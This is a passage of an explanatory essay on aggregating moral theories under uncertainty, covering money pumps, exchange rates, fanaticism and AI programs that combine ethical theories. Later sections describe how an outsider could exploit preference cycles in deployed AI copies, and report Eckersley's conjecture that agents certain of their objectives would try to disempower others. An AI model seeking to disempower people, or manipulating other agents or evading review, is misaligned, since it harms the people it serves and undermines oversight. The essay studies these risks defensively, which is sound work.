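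A fresh draw for each decision makes the recruiter's three swaps less reliable. Starting from A, Jason accepts C with a probability of 0.7, then B with 0.6, then A for £50 with 0.7. If a refusal ends the series, the chance that he completes the circuit is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294

Under majority voting the circuit was certain. The expected loss falls from £50 to £14.70 a round.

But the recruiter no longer needs a cycle, or even a third applicant. She can offer to replace A with B for a small fee, then offer A back for another. Only non-consequentialism favours the first swap, so Jason accepts it with probability 0.3. The other two theories favour the second, so he accepts that with probability 0.7. The probability that he pays both fees and ends up with A again is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Under majority voting, he would have refused the first swap. If each choice is settled by a fresh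 draw, any two options that the theories rank differently are enough for a money pump, which is most likely to succeed when credence is evenly divided between the two rankings.

If the recruiter can repeat offers Jason has refused, she will eventually succeed, because each repetition brings a new draw. On average she needs about 4.5 offers to complete the three swaps and 4.8 to complete the two swaps.

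Looking ahead doesn't stop the two-swap pump if the fees are small. When the draw picks non-consequentialism at the first offer, swapping still gives that theory a 30% chance of keeping B. But all three theories would prefer a single free lottery that gave each applicant the same chance of the job.

Jason could instead draw one theory at the start and follow it from then on. If its ranking is transitive, no series of swaps can take him from A back to a worse version of A. But this gives up compromise between the theories. In the three-motion case with equal credences, the outcome is worth 2 on the chosen theory and −2 on each of the other two. Before the draw, the expected value is −2/3 on every theory, so rejecting all three motions would be better on every theory. A theory with 1% credence would also have a 1% chance of governing the rest of his life. And if he later lost all confidence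 in the chosen theory, he would need a rule for drawing again that a recruiter couldn't trigger at will.

### Expecting a lottery but counting votes

Newberry and Ord combine the two approaches by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. But the delegates can compromise only if a suitable option is available. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects parties to compromise on a project only if each thinks it is at least half as promising as its own favourite.

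When Jason's delegates choose between two applicants, they have no third option to compromise on. Unless they can trade votes on some other question, each side would lose by giving way, so each delegate votes for the applicant they prefer. With only two options, the applicant with the most votes is the majority's choice, so the cycle over A, B and C returns.

The table shows how likely the recruiter is to complete each pump if she makes every offer once and the delegates consider only the current offer.

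| Procedure | Three swaps, A to C to B to A | Two swaps, A to B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry and Ord's procedure, with no compromise | 100% | 0% |
| A fresh draw for each decision | 29.4% | 21% |
| One draw, kept for every decision | 0% | 0% |

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar way to remove the randomness. In their proposal, moral theories bargain over what each would do if it won the lottery, and the agent then takes the option most likely to win. The procedure also reduces to a majority vote when there are only two options and the theories make no deal.

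Considering all three applicants at once doesn't restore consistency. Each theory's delegates still vote for their favourite, because no theory can gain from a deal without making another theory in the deal worse off. C wins with 40 votes. If A then withdraws, the virtue delegates switch to B, who beats C by 60 to 40.

A wider agenda could help. Delegates who knew that all three swaps were coming could unanimously refuse them as a package. They might also concede on an applicant in return for votes on the donation. But a recruiter who controls the timing can make each offer when nothing else is on the agenda.

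## Fixed exchange rates between theories, and what consistency costs

If Jason sets fixed exchange rates between his theories and maximises expected choiceworthiness, he can take decisions one at a time without following a dominated plan, even when a recruiter controls the timing. But the rates are hard to find, and the results can be hard to accept.

### Why constant rates keep choices consistent

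Suppose Jason finds his three theories equally credible and treats one unit on each as worth the same. Dismissal by email is worth −3 on virtue theory and +1 on each of the others, so its expected choiceworthiness is (−3 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3, against 0 for changing nothing. Secretly reading messages and refusing the donation also come to −1/3 each. Jason therefore rejects each motion separately, without having to know that the others are coming, and every theory stays at 0. With his original credences of 30%, 30% and 40%, the three totals are −0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so he still rejects all three motions.

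Other exchange rates can change which motions pass, but no fixed rates let all three pass. Let a theory's weight be its credence multiplied by its exchange rate. Each motion costs one theory 3 units and gives the other two 1 unit each, so it passes only if the theory it harms has less than a quarter of the total weight. Three theories can't all have less than a quarter. If one unit on virtue theory were worth ten on each of the others, Jason would reject dismissal by email and pass the other two motions. Virtue theory would end at +2 and the others at −2, an outcome that isn't dominated.

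The general reason is that each plan gets a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. If every theory ranks one plan above another, every term in the first plan's total is larger, so the total is larger. In the hiring case, suppose each theory values its first choice at 3, its second at 2 and its last at 1. C then scores 2.1, A 2.0 and B 1.9. Starting from A, Jason would swap to C and refuse every later offer. He would also hire C over B, which overrules a majority, as broad scoring does.

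The case of the forthcoming philosophy paper is a harder test, because the agent's credences change before she chooses. Suppose one unit on Theory 2 is worth *w* units on Theory 1. If the paper favours Theory 1, going up gains 1 unit on Theory 1, which has 60% credence, and loses 3 on Theory 2, which has 40%. She therefore goes up only if 0.6 is more than 1.2*w*, so *w* must be below 1/2. If the paper favours Theory 2, these figures are swapped between the theories, and she goes up only if *w* is above 2. No single rate meets both conditions, so she never follows the dominated plan of going up whichever theory the paper favours.

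She could follow it only if the rate changed with the news. Narrow variance voting changes the rate this way, in effect setting *w* to 1/3 when the paper favours Theory 1 and to 3 when it favours Theory 2.

Gustafsson therefore limits the guarantee to agents whose exchange rates stay fixed. If Jason reconsidered his rates every year, a recruiter could charge him to swap A for B before a change and to swap B back for A after it. While his rates stay fixed, he also doesn't need to remember options he has given up, so he satisfies decision-tree separability without the risks that came with it earlier.

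### Deriving the weighted sum

One argument for adding up the theories' values starts from a theorem about social preferences, not from exchange rates. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences and those of its members all obey expected utility theory, and the society respects unanimity, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2020) proves a version in which theories about the value of outcomes replace the members.

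Riedener assumes that each theory's ranking and the agent's overall ranking are transitive, cover every pair of options and satisfy the independence axiom. The rankings must also be continuous, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

A Pareto condition connects the theories to the overall ranking. If two options are equally good on every theory with positive probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is better overall. A further axiom keeps the overall ranking consistent when the probabilities of the theories change. From these premises it follows that the agent ranks options by

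p₁ × G₁(x) + p₂ × G₂(x) + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first theory and G₁(x) is the value of outcome x on that theory, in units that the theories share. For a risky option, she takes the expected value of this sum.

The Pareto condition implies that an option's overall value depends only on its value on each theory. Expected utility theory makes all of these values linear in probabilities, so a fair lottery between two options is worth the average of the two. Because overall value is linear and depends only on the theories' values, which are also linear, it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The weights are positive because an option that is better on one theory and no worse on the others must be better overall.

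Rival methods have to break one of the conditions. Pairwise majority voting breaks transitivity, and the Nash solution breaks independence. Riedener notes that My Favourite Theory breaks continuity if other theories settle the favourite's ties. Suppose the favourite ranks A and B equally and both above C, while another theory ranks B and C equally and both below A. Overall, A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity then requires some lottery between A and C to be better than B, but any lottery with some chance of C is worse than B on the favourite theory, and so worse overall.

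The theorem also gives a meaning to exchange rates between theories. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) describes Raphael, who can use a pill to relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin, and who is unsure whether animals matter less than people. Suppose he has 90% credence in the theory that favours Martha and 10% in the theory that favours Baldwin, and judges the two options equally good overall. This judgement fixes the exchange rate, because the difference in value between the options must then be nine times as large on the second theory as on the first (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9).

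### Where the rates come from

Gustafsson's objection to the argument from Harsanyi's theorem is that Raphael could have judged differently without breaking any of the axioms. Many overall rankings satisfy the axioms, each with its own weights, and the choice among them seems arbitrary. Gustafsson also cites MacAskill's complaint that the method works backwards. An agent wants a theory of moral uncertainty to tell her how good her options are overall, but here she has to supply those judgements herself.

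The theories' contents don't supply the rates either. Gustafsson takes an example from the philosopher John Broome about total and average utilitarianism. Giving one person in a population of eight billion an extra unit of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. At a rate of one to one, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence. Multiplying its values by eight billion would equalise the stakes in this case, but not in a world with a larger or smaller population, and nothing in either theory determines which population to use. Riedener quotes the philosopher Edward Gracely, who called such comparisons "essentially meaningless".

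Gustafsson argues that the difficulty returns in another form even if we grant that all theories measure moral value on one universal scale. On such a scale there can be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything alike, but with every difference in value a thousand times as large on the second as on the first. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally well, so an agent has no reason to divide her credence between them in one way rather than another. Yet choosing the split has the same effect as choosing an exchange rate. A death that counts for 1 on the first version counts for 500.5 on average if she splits her credence evenly, but for 10.99 if she gives the second version only 1% of her credence in utilitarianism.

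Gustafsson's tentative conclusion, that arbitrary rates may still be the best available if they stay constant, looks stronger when those rates are compared with the alternatives. The results of Jason's majority votes also depended on something arbitrary, the order of the interviews. A recruiter could control that order, but she can't control a rate that Jason has fixed in advance. Some decisions are also the same at many different rates. For example, Jason rejects all three motions as long as each theory has more than a quarter of the total weight.

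But consistency doesn't determine which exchange rates to use. Two agents with the same theories and credences could choose different rates and act in opposite ways for the rest of their lives without either following a dominated plan, and neither could give the other a reason to change.

### Theories without units

Theories that only rank options have no units of value to convert at an exchange rate. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, accept that expected choiceworthiness is undefined for such theories. As Tarsney puts it, a position in a ranking isn't something an agent can multiply by a probability.

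She could invent the missing numbers. Suppose non-consequentialism only ranks Jason's applicants B, C, A. If they get values of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, he hires C, as before. If they get 3, 1.1 and 1, C's total falls to 1.83 and he hires A, whose total is still 2.0. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, and nothing in the theory favours either. Jason could instead discard the numbers his other theories provide and use only rankings, but Arrow's theorem would then apply again.

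Keeping the invented numbers constant still protects him from the recruiter, but he loses the assurance that his choices accurately reflect the theory.

### When a small credence takes control

Fixed rates don't prevent fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues illustrate this in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. Under utilitarianism, which has 99% of the credence, entering the left room scores −1 and entering the right scores −2. Under a deontological theory with the other 1%, leaving someone in plain danger is far worse, and the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters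 the right room.

Szabo and colleagues define the complaint formally. A group of theories dominates a decision if the overall ranking matches the one those theories would produce alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would produce. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, she could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that would dominate the decision. They call a rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is *k*-fanatical however small *k* is.

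| Rule | How it scores an option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Credence-weighted average | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Lowest score on any theory | Pascalian |
| *k*-trimmed mean | Average after removing the highest and lowest scores, up to credence *k* at each end | Fanatical only for credences above *k* |
| Highest median | Score in the middle of the credence | Not fanatical for any credence below one half |

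The proof for expected choiceworthiness adds a theory on which even the smallest difference between two options is huge. If that difference is large enough, it outweighs the other theories however little credence the added theory has.

With trimming, this problem still arises once a theory's credence passes a threshold. With a 1% trim, the robot ignores the deontological theory when its credence is 1%, and enters the left room. If the credence rises to 1.1%, trimming no longer removes the theory, and the robot goes right. The median has no such threshold below one half, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with more than half the credence then determines every choice, however much is at stake according to the other theories.

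Both of their alternatives also lose the guarantee against dominated plans. Suppose exactly one of Jason's three motions will come up, with equal probability. Each motion scores −3, +1 and +1, so its median is +1 and Jason passes whichever one comes up. But before he knows which it will be, passing it has an expected value of −1/3 on every theory, while rejecting it has a value of 0. A 10% trim fails in the earlier example with ten theories and ten motions. For each motion, it removes the one theory that loses 10 units, so every motion passes and every theory ends 1 unit worse off.

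These rules also need exchange rates between theories. Szabo and colleagues assume from the start that all the theories use the same scale.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord call intransitivity "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism, and cite an argument about ordinary uncertainty from Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, develop that argument with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is less than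 one in 10²¹.

An agent starts with a good payoff for certain. If a slight fall in probability sometimes can't be made up for by any increase in the payoff, she is timid, because she turns down an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. If a large enough increase can always make up for it, a series of improvements leads from certainty to a gamble whose probability of paying off is as small as anyone likes. By transitivity, that last gamble is better than the certain payoff, and an agent who accepts this is reckless. She can avoid both timidity and recklessness only by giving up transitivity.

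This doesn't automatically carry over to moral uncertainty. The devil varies the probability of a payoff, but an agent's credences in moral theories are the same for every option. But options can differ in how many theories they have value on. Suppose an agent has equal credence in 101 theories. Option 0 is worth 1 on all of them. Each later option is worth nothing on one more theory and ten times as much on the rest, so option 1 is worth 10 on 100 theories and option 2 is worth 100 on 99. Each step gives up the value on a theory in which she has less than 1% credence.

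| Rule | What it does in the series | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness at one-to-one rates | Takes every step, until only one theory gains anything | Protection from fanaticism |
| Pairwise majority votes | Takes 99 steps, then prefers option 0 to the result by 99 to 2 | Transitivity |
| Highest median | Refuses to go beyond option 50, however large the next payoff | Sensitivity to stakes, and protection from dominated plans |

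So the trilemma applies to moral theories, at least when their values have no upper limit, and a parliament that votes on pairs is intransitive. But this doesn't show that every parliament must be intransitive. My Favourite Theory is timid in this series, because it rules out the step that abandons the favourite theory, however much the other theories would gain. Newberry and Ord suggest in a footnote that timid methods for moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

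Beckstead and Thomas take another approach to moral uncertainty, using Harsanyi's theorem. If the agent and all her theories obey expected utility theory and she respects the Pareto condition, her overall values are a weighted sum of theirs, with positive weights. If even one theory has no upper limit on value, the sum has none either, so she must be reckless. Different exchange rates can't prevent this, because a lower rate for the unbounded theory only raises the stakes at which it determines her choices. The result assumes that her theories agree that the payoff is good, since otherwise their values might cancel out. The Pareto condition is most plausible when her moral and factual uncertainties are independent.

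Capping the overall value would make her timid instead, but she would then sometimes act against all her theories. Suppose that on every theory each life saved has equal value, and she caps the total at the value of a million lives. She can save a million people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving ten million. Every theory ranks the gamble higher, since it saves five million on average, but she takes the certain million.

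Timidity can also make distant events matter to present choices. For an agent close to her cap, saving many more people adds almost nothing. Whether she is close to it may depend on how well things once went in remote galaxies that she can't affect.

Recklessness can expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose a gamble saves 2 people with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. The expected number saved is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a reckless agent who had played this gamble would trade any result for a fresh gamble of the same kind, even if trading meant saving one fewer person. She would therefore always trade and end up with the original gamble minus one life, which is worse on every theory that values saving lives. Constant exchange rates rule out dominated plans only when the expected values are finite.

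## Programs that aggregate ethical theories, and how exposed they are

Several groups have written programs that combine ethical theories. The programs use versions of the rules that Jason considered, so we can often work out how someone could exploit them, even where nobody has tried.

### Agents trained on trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained software agents by trial and error in a small grid world. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X is from 1 to 10, and the agent can flick a switch to divert it onto one bystander. Each agent divides its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only the people the agent itself harms.

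Ecoffet and Lehman compare two imperfect voting rules instead of looking for a perfect one, and they cite Arrow's theorem as the reason. They take the theorem to mean that a designer must give up either unanimity or the requirement that adding an action that isn't chosen leaves the decision unchanged. That requirement is contraction consistency rather than Arrow's independence condition, but a parliament that follows the majority between any two options still can't always meet it.

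Under their first rule, Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step it can cast votes for or against any action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. A separate neural network represents each theory and learns when to use its votes by competing with the other network. When there was only one trolley, each network cast all its votes for its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. With two trolleys in a row, the networks saved votes on the first if little was at stake, and the outcome depended somewhat on the stakes.

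Agents using Nash voting also missed compromises. In another task, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley onto two people or do nothing. These actions scored −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but agents using Nash voting almost never chose it. Agents using the second rule, a form of variance voting, chose it when their credences in the two theories were similar.

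Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting averages each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters, instead of calculating it from the current menu, so it responds to the stakes even when there are only two options. Its weakness appeared when they added a "doomsday" action, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but adding it made the agents much less likely to flick the switch. The table shows how large the effect would be if the task were a single choice and X were equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10.

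| People on the track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to flick the switch | The same, with the doomsday action available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarianism's scores so much that rescaling almost erases the difference between harming one person and harming ten. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

Once training is over, though, this kind of variance voting should be hard to exploit. Ecoffet and Lehman note that if the variances stay constant, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the theories' scores, so it has fixed exchange rates. Retraining the agent or changing its credences can change the variances, and therefore the rates. A developer who did this every month would give outsiders the same opportunity that Jason would by reconsidering his rates every year.

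Nash voting gives less protection. In a single choice between two options it amounts to a majority vote, so three theories with Jason's rankings would cycle if each offer came with a fresh budget. The trolley tasks couldn't reveal this because they involved only two theories, one of which nearly always has a majority. Ecoffet and Lehman also wonder whether one network might learn to make the other use up its votes by creating high-stakes situations for it. They didn't investigate this, but an outsider who chose which decisions the agent faced could try the same thing.

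They also warn against drawing a theory at random for each step. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, an agent that draws anew at every step has a 63% chance of shutting it down within a thousand steps.

### Parliaments for budgets and driverless cars

Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool to help people divide a budget among charitable projects. Users set their credences in several worldviews and choose an aggregation method, such as My Favourite Theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness, approval voting, the Borda rule or Nash bargaining. By default, each extra dollar for a project is worth less than the one before, and under approval voting a delegate accepts any allocation she values at least 80% as much as her ideal one.

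The tool's Borda rule compares only whole projects, because comparing every division of the budget would take too much computing. Adding a project to the list can therefore change which one wins. The tool also can't model bargains over time, such as a loan in which one worldview gets less money this year in return for more next year. A charity that ran the tool afresh each year could end up with a dominated plan, as Jason did by voting on his three motions separately.

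Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, examined the Borda rule as a way for AI systems to respect a whole population's values. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. They used 51,122 people's answers to estimate support for six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who cross legally. They then gave each principle a share of 100 delegates and compared the Borda rule with majority voting and My Favourite Theory.

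The Borda rule seemed to respect slightly more principles on average, but the researchers declined to call it better. The results depended heavily on how they defined the principles, and they left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalise. Each dilemma had only two options, so the experiment couldn't show a cycle or the effect of adding a third option.

A program by Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, is easier to assess. They trained three language models on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, gave the theories equal weight, and divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation. They calculated the standard deviation over the current menu because the representative set of actions they would have preferred was difficult to choose. With two options, their program therefore follows the majority, so its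 choices could cycle if the three models ever ranked three actions as Jason's theories do.

### A robot that overrules both its theories

Even a single decision can go against every theory if credences vary from one action to another. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should vary, because some theories are harder than others to apply reliably in a given situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either a scarce supply of insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand room.

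The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences. The other 40% is in two-level utilitarianism, which uses moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Because the robot has little computing power, its forecasts are unreliable. For each room, if a theory's verdict depends on a forecast, the robot multiplies its credence in that theory by 0.1. It then rescales the credences for that room to add up to 1.

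Both theories need a forecast to evaluate the left room, so their credences there stay at 60% and 40%. Two-level utilitarianism evaluates the right room using a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight and its share rises to 87%.

| Room | Act utilitarianism: score × credence | Two-level utilitarianism: score × credence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 × 0.60 | 4 × 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Right | 0 × 0.13 | 3 × 0.87 | 2.61 |

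The robot enters the right room, although both theories prefer the left room. If the credences had been 60% and 40% for both rooms, the left would have won by 2.2 to 1.2.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules. The context must be able to shift the credences to any values. The rule must also be responsive, meaning that whenever one theory scores option A higher than some theory scores option B, some set of credences makes A win. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets this condition. In the robot's case, two-level utilitarianism gives the worse room a 3, while act utilitarianism gives the better room only a 1.

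They don't consider this a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because a larger share of them applied to the selective departments.

The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. The robot has reason to distrust its forecast about the insulin, and it could allow for that by lowering the scores that depend on the forecast. If two-level utilitarianism's score for the left room fell below 3, that theory would rank the right room higher, and the robot would no longer be overruling both theories. With its current scores, the robot would pay a small fee to exchange the left room for the right, which is a loss according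 to both theories.

Szabo and Modgil also suggest that credences might depend on which options are available. Suppose a driverless car in a tunnel can save three pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. If the car could also scrape along the wall, probably injuring two people, the sacrifice might go beyond what morality requires, which would be a reason to give less credence to the utilitarian verdict. If credences shift in this way, even maximising expected choiceworthiness could violate contraction consistency.

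### Language models as delegates

Language models make it easy to build delegates that can argue in ordinary language. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot, both built on GPT-4o, that reliably answered in line with their theories in a validation study. The study measured how the chatbots influenced people, and the chatbots didn't vote. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines four language models' judgements of how acceptable someone's behaviour is, but the models don't represent different ethical theories.

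Debate may also change the delegates' views. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed a moral scenario, tried to reach a consensus and then privately rated the decision from 1 to 7. Groups gave more utilitarian answers than single models did. If a deontological delegate shifted in the same way, utilitarianism would gain votes without any change in the agent's credences.

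*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents a program that compares whole courses of action and can rank theories by priority. If every theory has a different priority, a lower one matters only when all those above it rate the options equally. The program then works like My Favourite Theory with a tie-breaker, and its preferences can't cycle as long as each theory's ranking is transitive. If two theories have the same priority, the program needs another rule to settle their disagreements.

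### Cycles within a single model

A delegate built from a language model might not have a transitive ranking in the first place. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and applied three tests.

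| What the test requires | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches at least half the choices on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking matches at least 90% of the choices on every pair | 8 |
| The choices could come from a random mixture of consistent rankings | 13 |

Each of the 24 sets that failed the first test contains a cycle. Still, the models' choices were far from random, since coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles in only about one in 400 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

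Reversing the order of the options within each pair changed the model's ranking or the cycles in it in 26 of 30 comparisons. This sensitivity to order could create a money pump with only two options. If a model prefers whichever option is listed first, someone can list B first and charge it to swap A for B, then list A first and charge it to swap back.

Averaging hid most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers across severity levels and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averaged data but not on any of its 12 separate sets. An exploiter deals with individual answers, so good average results don't show that a model can't be exploited. The tests covered only immediate answers, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

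Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compare a language model to a parliament in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models to make repeated choices in four areas, including whom a driverless car should sacrifice. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the cycles they found, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better. On the driverless-car questions, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

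This can be true even though Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets could come from such a mixture, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking does and still fail an exact test. Either way, telling a model to follow one ethical theory doesn't guarantee consistent choices.

Cycles also occur outside ethics. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), when language models judged long answers to questions, cycles appeared in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Choosing at random between each pair of three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

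None of these studies reports a money-pump test on a parliament.

### Putting a number on exposure

Economists already have a way to measure how much an exploiter could gain from a shopper's inconsistent choices. Suppose a shopper pays $11 for one basket of goods on a day when a second basket costs $8. Later she pays $9 for the second basket when the first costs $7. Someone who bought each basket on its cheap day and sold it to her on the day she wanted it would make $5 from the $20 she spent. The money pump index for this cycle is therefore 25%:

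index = amount an exploiter could extract ÷ amount spent in the cycle

A shopper's overall score is the average over all her cycles. Twenty-five purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, avoids checking them all by putting the purchases in random orders, taking a small set of cycles from each order and correcting for the over-representation of short cycles. Grocery records from 494 households showed that 396 had made inconsistent choices, and their average index was about 6%.

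A similar index for a moral parliament could use the largest fee at which each majority still votes for its swap. Suppose that, according to each of Jason's theories, moving up one place in its ranking of the applicants is worth £1,000 from the hardship fund. Each swap in the cycle passes with the votes of two theories, each of which gains one place, so a recruiter could charge almost £1,000 per swap, or almost £3,000 per circuit. If the job pays £30,000, the three decisions in a circuit involve £90,000, and the index is about 3.3%. The index doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories, because it uses only the value in money of a place in each theory's own ranking.

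This index would miss dominated plans without a visible cycle, such as passing the three motions. A broader test could run the agent through many simulated series of decisions and compare each result with the alternatives. For each alternative, the tester would find the smallest gain any theory would get from switching to it, measuring each gain as a share of that theory's range of scores. The agent's score would be the largest of these minimum gains, and it would be positive only if the agent's plan was dominated. In the three-motion example, passing nothing raises every theory's score from −1 to 0 on a range from −3 to +2, so the agent's score is 20%.

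### One theory or several

A designer could avoid majority cycles by giving an AI system a single transitive theory. But if that theory were wrong, the system would repeat the same error in every decision, with no other theory to offset it.

The three motions show how large this drawback can be. An agent that follows virtue theory alone ends at +2 on virtue theory and −2 on each of the others, while a parliament that passes all three motions ends at −1 on every theory. If the theories are equally credible, there is a two-thirds chance that the correct one ranks the parliament's dominated plan above the single-theory agent's consistent one. The single-theory plan may therefore be a bad gamble, even though no alternative does better on one theory without doing worse on another.

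Repeated exploitation could reverse this comparison, because a parliament that loses a little each time around a cycle might eventually do worse than an agent with the wrong theory. The choice between aggregation and a single theory therefore depends on whether the designer can keep these losses small, how confident she is in the single theory, and whether the system follows that theory consistently.

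### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single objective function. His argument uses theorems about the value of different populations, in which several attractive principles together produce a cycle. He doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, which he thinks may not apply to AI systems.

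For example, start with a population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. If there are enough extra people, giving everyone the same very low but positive level of welfare seems at least as good. Making all of them slightly happier is then an improvement. But it seems that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. No consistent ranking can satisfy all these principles.

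Eckersley points out that this result also applies to a parliament. It applies to fixed exchange rates too, because the weighted sum they produce is also a consistent ranking and so must violate one of the principles. A complete, consistent ranking protects an agent from money pumps, but it is the kind of ranking Eckersley doesn't trust.

He proposes that the system be uncertain about which ranking is right. He proves that if a theorem's principles form a cycle of n steps, at least one step has at least a 1/n probability of being violated. Every possible ranking violates at least one step, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. The supermajority threshold of 1 − 1/N follows from the same arithmetic.

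Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals. An uncertain agent still needs a way to act, and he admits that doing nothing, choosing at random, asking a person and the other available methods all have drawbacks. The agent would also need to remember which options it had given up.

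### What deployment changes

An AI system that makes many decisions gives an exploiter many opportunities, especially if outsiders supply the options. With ten options, 45 questions are enough to learn every pairwise preference and check all 120 groups of three for cycles. If the developer runs many identical copies, an exploiter who finds a cycle in one can use it on the others. The exploiter could also ask a different copy to approve each of the recruiter's three swaps, so that no copy had a record of what the others had given up.

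A log shared by all the copies would prevent this if the copies refused any result that every theory ranked below one they had already given up. A limit on reversals would sometimes help too. If Jason could change his choice only twice, the recruiter's three swaps would stop at B, before Jason paid anything. But the limit would not protect him from the recruiter who charges £50 to leave him alone, because Jason pays at once without changing his choice.

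Human review can catch other cases. Eckersley suggests, among other things, that an agent should ask for supervision unless its best option is ahead by a set margin. If the agent referred every vote won by two thirds of the delegates or fewer, a person would see at least one step of every three-way cycle. In Jason's case, that step is the swap from C to B.

The reviewer would need to see the log as well as the vote. On its own, a 60 to 40 preference for B over C looks reasonable, and Eckersley warns that people can easily make chains of decisions with bad consequences. Longer cycles and some series of separate motions could also go unreviewed. In the example with ten theories, every motion passes with 90% of the vote, so the agent would never ask for help.
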